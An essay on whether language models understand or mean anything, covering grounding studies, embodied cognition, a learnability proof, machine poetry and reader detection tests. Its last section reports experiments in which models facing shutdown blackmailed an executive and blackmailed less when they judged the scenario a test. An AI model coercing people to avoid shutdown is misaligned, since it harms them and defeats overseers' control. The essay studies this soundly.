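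Inference has limits. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that blind and sighted participants both said elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. It also mentions a study where most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruit and vegetables but didn't use colour when sorting them into groups. This is rather like how some models can rate a word for emotion but seldom mention emotion unprompted.

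Blind people learn some subtle associations that you might expect to depend on seeing colours. Sighted people tend to say that red is heavier than yellow, and Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people who had been blind from an early age said so too, though less strongly.

This is good evidence that people can know a lot about colours without seeing them. It is weaker evidence about language models, because a person born blind has touched ripe tomatoes, felt the heat of a fire and cut her finger. Her word "red" is connected to other words that her remaining senses support. Harnad described this indirect route for "zebra", so he can accept all of these results. The text-only model tests the more radical claim, since it has no senses for the route to start from. Its ratings show that it can also learn a lot about colour, but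 Harnad would say that knowing how people rate "tomato" is still knowing about words.

### Moving your hand while you read

Some psychologists think that understanding a sentence always involves the body. Trott's *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)* draws on the cognitive scientist Ben Bergen to explain their hypothesis that when you read about kicking, you use some of the same brain tissue you use to kick, and that this simulation is part of understanding the sentence.

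In 2002 Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported an experiment that became some of the best-known evidence for this idea. People read sentences and pressed a button to say whether each made sense. To reach the button, they had to move a hand towards or away from their body. They were quicker when the movement matched the sentence, such as pulling the hand back for "Open the drawer" or pushing it forward for "Close the drawer". Psychologists call this the *action-sentence compatibility effect*. If understanding "Open the drawer" uses the parts of the brain that control pulling, those parts would already be prepared for a pull.

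Twenty years later, a large group that included both Glenberg and Kaschak published a new test of one version of the experiment, run in 18 laboratories. The group fixed its methods and analysis before collecting data, so nobody could choose a favourable analysis afterwards. No laboratory found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate was practically zero, so the original experiment, though cleverly designed, is now weak evidence.

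Defenders of the bodily theory have other evidence. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* mentions studies in which language about actions activated the brain's motor cortex and language about colour or movement activated visual areas. It also reports the usual objection, that such activity may accompany understanding without contributing to it. Similarly, some people move their lips when they read silently, but most of them could understand the page without doing so.

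The paper distinguishes three possibilities. Simulation might be necessary for understanding, helpful but not necessary, or neither. Brain damage is better evidence here than a scan because it shows what happens when something is missing. Xu and colleagues cite work in which damage to the motor cortex made people worse at processing action words. That supports at least the second possibility. To establish the first, researchers would have to find people who don't know what "kick" means because they can't simulate kicking, which is a much bigger loss than being slow or making extra mistakes.

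Not all defenders of grounded cognition claim that every concept depends on the body. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* explains that concepts can also be grounded in the situation or in regularities of the environment, such as gravity always pulling downwards. So the failure to replicate one effect doesn't refute the theory. But the argument against chatbots depends on the strong version of the theory, in which a system with no body to simulate with understands nothing, and none of these experiments supports that version.

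*Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* also used this kind of experiment, on models that handle both text and pictures. It tested whether a model picks up physical details that a sentence implies but doesn't state. For instance, an egg in a frying pan has a different shape from an egg in a carton. The models were sensitive to implied colour and shape but not to size, orientation or loudness, and they couldn't fully account for how people responded to the same material. Training on pictures evidently gives a model some of what people draw on when they read, but even a match with people's responses would show only that the model connects sentences with pictures in a similar way.

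### A proof about learning from text

Experiments show what particular models have learned, but in 2021 William Merrill and colleagues used mathematics to study what any system could learn. They imagined a learner that sees expressions in an unknown language and can check whether two of them have the same value. Programmers often write such comparisons into their code as checks, for example asserting that "3 + 4" equals "7". The learner gets true answers but is never shown what the expressions stand for. Its task is to represent expressions so that it can tell from the representations alone whether two of them mean the same.

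Suppose first that every expression has a fixed value wherever it occurs. The learner can then list all possible expressions in a fixed order, shortest first. When it meets a new expression, it goes down the list, asks whether each entry has the same value, and uses the first match as the new expression's representation. Both "3 + 4" and "14 − 7" are represented as "7". The search always ends because the learner will eventually reach the new expression itself.

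Now suppose an expression's value can depend on context. The value of "x + 1" is 3 if an earlier line of the program sets x to 2, and 8 if that line sets x to 7. The learner needs a representation of the expression that gives the right result in every program where it might appear. Merrill and colleagues proved that for some classes of languages like this, no algorithm can construct such a representation from the answers, however long it runs.

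English depends on context. "I am thirsty" may be true when the child says it and false when her father does. The theorem doesn't show that language models must fail at English, because it is about artificial languages and requires a method that never goes wrong. A model that handles "I" correctly in nearly every conversation is good enough for most purposes. In some ways real text is also harder to learn from than the theorem assumes, and in others it is easier. It contains lies and mistakes, and people rarely write down that two phrases mean the same thing, but it also contains stories, instructions and arguments, which are much richer than a list of comparisons.

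The favourable half of the result is more relevant to meaning. In the simple language, the learner can always tell whether two expressions have the same value, which is all the paper's standard requires. But it can't tell from these answers which numbers the expressions are about, just as a machine can get every sum right whether its numerals stand for their usual numbers or for twice as much.

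## What machine poems and machine demands show

In 1982, the American literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagined someone walking along a beach and finding the first stanza of Wordsworth's "A slumber did my spirit seal" in the sand. She assumes somebody wrote it with a stick. Then a wave comes in and draws back, leaving the second stanza below the first.

Knapp and Michaels think she now has two options. She can suppose that someone made the marks, perhaps Wordsworth's ghost or a sea that can think, and go on reading. Or she can conclude that the marks are an accident, in which case there is nothing to read. *AI-generated podcasts* (2025) quotes their conclusion that "marks produced by chance are not words at all but only resemble them", and says they also used computer-generated texts as an example.

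Michaels, in *Action/intention/interpretation/ambition*, still defends this. He argues that anyone who sees the marks as lines of English verse already sees them as the work of someone who knew English and had the idea of a poetic line. He also thinks that without an author, readers have nothing to be right or wrong about. The poem ends with a dead woman carried round by the turning earth "with rocks, and stones, and trees", which some readers find bleak and others consoling. If Wordsworth wrote it, they can argue about what he meant. If the sea did, a reader can still say that the lines make her think of her grandmother, but she can't be right or wrong that they are about her grandmother.

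In 1946, two other American critics, W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley, had argued that an author's intention does not fix what a poem means. A poem is written in a public language, and readers have to work out its meaning from the words. If a poet says that her poem about a bus strike is really about the fall of Troy, and nothing in the poem supports this, she is wrong. But Wimsatt and Beardsley also said that a poem comes out of a head and not out of a hat. They accepted that every poem has a mind as its cause and denied only that this mind decides what the poem means. So their argument does not clearly extend to words made by waves, even though "trees" means trees in English whatever put it there.

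Michaels thinks they mistake an intention for a cause, something that happened in the poet's head before she wrote. On his view, her intention is what she is doing in writing the line, and she describes it when she answers the question "What do you mean by that?" He borrows an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who asked whether anyone can say "bububu" and mean "If it doesn't rain I shall go for a walk". Michaels says he could, to a friend from his Wittgenstein reading group or even to himself, as long as saying it made sense to him.

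The "bububu" example shows that a speaker can mean something by a noise that has no public meaning. The case of the waves depends on a different claim, that words can't have a public meaning when nobody means anything by them, and the example doesn't support it.

The waves are also a poor model for a chatbot, because they produced Wordsworth's stanza by coincidence, while a chatbot produces English because of its training. If Knapp and Michaels want to exclude the chatbot, they have to argue from its lack of intentions, not from chance. Egan and Rovira (2025), in *AI, poetry and readers*, disagree about whether a chatbot handles words at all. Rovira says that a computer works with high and low voltages and that words appear only on the screen. Egan objects to a colleague's similar claim that ChatGPT "does not generate words". He thinks the claim is true only if we decide in advance that words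 must come from people. Egan is more convincing, since nobody finds words by looking at single neurons either. But the presence of English words on a page doesn't show that anyone has written a poem.

### Nothing but poetry

The American poet and programmer Allison Parrish starts from the same lack of intentions but reaches nearly the opposite view. According to *Computational Poetry is Lost Poetry* (Kreminski, 2024), Parrish holds that language models can't perform speech acts, so their output can't be an assertion, a promise or a demand, and by default can only be poetry. She doesn't call the model a poet, because it isn't responsible for presenting its output as a poem.

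Kreminski compares this with found poetry, where someone notices a few striking lines in, say, an instruction manual and presents them as a poem. Kreminski thinks poetry machines lose poems for people to find, by producing lines without understanding their effect. Tale-Spin, a story-writing program from the 1970s, once produced a story about a thirsty ant called Henry who walks to the river, slips and falls in. The story ends with "Gravity drowned", because the program treated gravity as a character that could drown, like the ant. Readers still remember the sentence, although its effect was lost on the program. Kreminski argues that a machine that fully understood the effects of its output would be less useful to poets, because it would leave them nothing to find.

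This is a good account of "Gravity drowned". It fits a birthday verse much less well, because a user who asks a chatbot for eight rhyming lines about her uncle's boat gets what she asked for and discovers nothing. Parrish's fallback is also too broad. If a debt-collection firm has a model write "Pay £200 by Friday", the customer should not treat the letter as a poem. A more modest version of her view seems right, which is that someone can make a poem out of text with no speech act behind it. The walker could photograph the sand and publish the picture as a found poem, and readers could then ask her what she meant by it.

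*Generative Theories, Pretrained Responses* (2024) describes poets on social media who now concede that language models can write poems on demand but insist that these poems lack something essential to true poetry, such as style or emotion. If that quality were in the words, careful readers should be able to notice that it is missing.

### What readers can tell

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published the best-known test of this in 2024. They had ChatGPT-3.5 imitate ten poets, from Chaucer to the living American poet Dorothea Lasky, and kept the first five poems it wrote for each. According to Springer Nature's media release, *Artificial Intelligence*, 1,634 people each saw ten poems, five by one of the poets and five by the machine. They correctly identified whether the poet or the machine had written a poem 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance. In a second experiment,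 other readers scored poems on 14 qualities, including beauty and originality, and Smithsonian Magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?* reports that many preferred the chatbot's work.

The poems themselves are less impressive than these results. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, went through all fifty and found one that simply copied out the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*, and another in which art is a beacon of hope "that helps us to cope and to cope". He also found a rule that sorts the collection with about 88 per cent accuracy. It assigns a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas that rhyme AABB or ABAB. (The rule's six mistakes about the human poems include all five of Shakespeare's own sonnets.)

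So the two sets of poems differed visibly, but the readers didn't know which differences to look for. Nine in ten of them read poetry a few times a year or less. Porter and Machery suggest the readers liked the machine's poems because they were easier to follow, and Davis agrees. He expects readers would do very well if they first saw five labelled examples of each kind. Literary Hub's *On the Report of Poetry’s Death* adds that, by the researchers' account, participants found the task very hard and were partly answering at random.

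Later studies used newer models, and some used readers with more training. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), Marklová, Vinš and colleagues gave GPT-4.5 the beginnings of 16 Czech poems and asked for one more stanza of each. They then showed 126 native speakers a mixture of its stanzas and the real ones. The readers identified the author correctly 45.8 per cent of the time, and those who knew more about poetry did no better. One of the original poems, in free verse, describes two old acquaintances who meet among tanks of jellyfish. GPT-4.5 continued it in rhyme and had time stop when the speaker looks into the other's eyes.

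In *Creating a digital poet*, Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026) describe spending seven months teaching GPT-4 to write Hebrew poetry in the style of a workshop. They introduced a principle, had the model draft poems, criticised the drafts and asked for revisions. The model never mastered rhyme and metre, but its free verse improved, and when asked to choose a name, it chose Naomi Efron. Fifty humanities students and graduates then each judged whether a human had written each of six poems, three by the model and three by established poets. They judged the human poems to be human 54 per cent of the time and the model's poems to be human 52 per cent of the time, and gave 153 correct answers out of 300. With so few judgments, the study could have missed a slight ability to tell the poems apart. The people running the workshop had also chosen which of the model's poems to test.

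More specialised readers have struggled too. *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026) gave 600 classical Chinese poems to four people who had studied such poetry at school for over ten years, and concludes that even they find it extremely difficult to tell a model's work from a person's. But none of the four was a professional poet, and these studies don't show how a leading critic would judge a whole book.

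A whole book might be easier to judge than a single poem. In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry*, Biswas, Tabassum and colleagues (2026) had three models imitate eleven living poets who write in English. Excluding common words such as "the", the poets used 13,574 different words in a collection of about 105,000, while one of the models, Llama 3.3, used only 5,868 in about 164,000. Llama often repeated phrases such as "gentle breeze" and "whispered promise", which seem unremarkable in one poem but become noticeable after several dozen uses.

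### Why a wrong guess settles so little

These studies test whether readers can work out a poem's origin from its words. If they can't, the origin may still matter to what the poem means. In *Machine art or machine artists?*, Linson illustrates this with a musical example. Suppose scholars discover a lost work by Bach that opens with the same notes as "Rudolph the Red-Nosed Reindeer". A modern listener can't help thinking of the reindeer, but Bach wasn't alluding to the song, which didn't exist yet. A crude robot that combines notes at random might also produce the tune, without alluding to anything. A songwriter who used the same notes today might well be making a joke. Because the notes are the same in all three cases, a listener couldn't tell from the sound alone who or what had produced them.

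Linson takes the general point from the American philosopher Arthur Danto, who imagined an exhibition of identical red squares. One was a landscape, one a religious painting and one just a red thing that nobody had made as art. Jefferson's demand that a sonnet be caused by feelings depends on the same idea. Linson goes further and says that an artwork's maker must have a conscience, and so must be conscious. The Bach example shows only that what a work refers to depends on how it came about, and a defender of teleosemantics can say that training is one way a work comes about.

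Whether or not readers can spot machine poems doesn't settle whether machines can mean anything. Davis's rule would also pick out many verses written for greetings cards and retirement parties by people who meant what they wrote.

Readers care about a poem's origin when they think they know it. The Czech readers gave lower ratings to poems they believed a machine had written, even though on average they rated the machine's poems at least as highly as the human ones. The University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026) reports that people found identical writing less authentic and less enjoyable when they thought AI had helped with it. Some of this is probably prejudice. But a woman who receives a poem about her dead father, and later learns that her friend had a chatbot write it, may think less of it without having misjudged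 its lines, because she took the poem as evidence that her friend had spent an evening thinking about him.

One poem in the Hebrew collection, "My Name in a Voice Not Mine", begins "The first time I said 'I', / It sounded like someone else." Tohar and colleagues say such self-reference narrows the difference between people and machines. But a human poet could have written the same lines in the voice of a machine, and readers wouldn't conclude that she was one. The model had been trained on many texts about machines that wonder who they are, and its teachers had asked it to invent a name and a portrait of itself. The lines could come equally well from a machine that doubts its own voice or from one that has learned what people expect such a machine to say.

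### "Cancel the 5pm wipe"

Demands are easier to investigate, because a demand is supposed to lead to something. In June 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues published experiments, carried out with the AI company Anthropic, in which a model made a demand on its own behalf. They gave Anthropic's model Claude control of an email account at a fictional company. Claude could learn from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut Claude down at 5pm that day. Claude wrote to him, threatened to tell his wife and the board, and said, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

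The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced. When they ran a version of the experiment on models from several developers, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent. The blackmail message is a much better candidate for a demand than a chatbot's stray remark about wages, because it tells a particular person what to do, by when, and what will happen if he doesn't. Four questions help to decide whether it is a demand.

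Nobody at the imaginary company wanted the shutdown cancelled. The researchers had told the model to promote American industry, so it might have wanted to avoid shutdown only to follow that instruction. They tested this by telling it that its replacement would pursue the same goal. Models often still made threats, so the instruction doesn't fully explain this behavior. The model may have wanted to keep running, or it may have been continuing a familiar kind of story, since a thriller reader would expect blackmail from a plot with an affair, a deadline and a machine facing shutdown.

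The request only partly persists when the wording changes. When the researchers added an instruction not to use employees' private affairs as leverage, blackmail became much rarer but didn't stop. In another version, they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was being tested. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was a test.

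That difference is roughly what we would expect if the model wanted to survive, because wants normally work together with beliefs, and there is no point in threatening a man who doesn't exist. It could also arise if the model was only playing a part. We might expect such a model to play the part just as willingly when it recognises the fiction, but it may have more than one part and switch to the well-behaved assistant when it notices a test. General tests of whether models' preferences are consistent can't settle which explanation is right, because the same model could give steady answers in either part.

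**Does the system act on a refusal?** The experiment measured whether the model made the threat, but the fictional executive never had a chance to refuse. A person who wanted to stop the shutdown would act on a refusal, perhaps by carrying out the threat, offering better terms or looking for another way to stay. A model with an email account could do all of these. If it simply accepted the refusal, that would count heavily against its having wanted anything.

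**Does it have standing to demand?** *Standing* here means being in a position to make a claim that others have to answer. A kidnapper with no right to a ransom can still demand one, but his lack of standing affects what the hearer owes. Claude had no right to blackmail anyone. It also offered to keep a secret, but it is unclear whom the executive could have held to that offer. If the company had later started another copy of the model with access to the same mailbox, that copy might have found the affair without knowing about the bargain.

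### A spokesman and a baby

The questions test more than whether the speaker has a living body, because human speakers can get different answers. For example, a spokesman may read out a union's demand for a five per cent pay rise. The members want the money, and he may be a press officer who will get none of it. He gives the same figure whether a journalist asks politely or the employer shouts at him, so the demand persists when the wording changes. If the employer refuses, the members may vote to strike, though he may only read out another statement. His standing comes from the union that appointed him.

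A hungry baby's cry gets almost the opposite answers. The baby herself wants milk, or at least needs it, and nobody has appointed her to ask for it. The cry has no wording to change, but if you change what surrounds it, she still cries, whether her father sings, apologises or leaves the room. If he doesn't feed her, she cries harder. She can't make a claim as the union can, give reasons for it or agree to wait until six. Her father still has to feed her, because she needs milk and he is her father. Most people would say that she demands milk only in a loose sense, since she may not know that there is anyone to demand it from.

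So a spokesman can make a real demand for something he doesn't want, and a cry of real hunger may hardly count as a demand. Claude's message is worded like the spokesman's statement and might come from something like the want behind the cry, but Claude doesn't represent a union or get hungry.

The rival accounts of meaning give these verdicts on the wave's stanza, the Hebrew poem and the threat:

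| Where meaning comes from | Stanza left by a wave | "My Name in a Voice Not Mine" | "Cancel the 5pm wipe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living need | Not a poem | Not the machine's poem, since nothing is at stake for it | Not a demand |
| The senses | Not a poem | Only if its words connect to something the model has perceived | Not enough to decide, because perceiving isn't wanting |
| Function and training history | Not a poem, since nothing selected the marks | Possibly, if training gave the model states about its subject | A demand if training selected the states behind it for keeping the model running |
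| Public language | Not a poem, since English doesn't explain the marks | A poem in Hebrew, whoever or whatever wrote it | Has the words of a demand, and is one if the model can answer for it |
| Interpretation | Not a poem | A poem if the best explanation is that the model meant to write one | A demand if wanting to keep running predicts what the model does next |

Every account denies that the wave's stanza means anything, but for different reasons, so the example does little to show which account is right. The accounts disagree more about the threat, and two of their verdicts on it depend on facts that researchers could find out. Researchers could look for the training that produced the behaviour. They could also have the executive reply "No", leave the model its email account, and record what it does before five o'clock.
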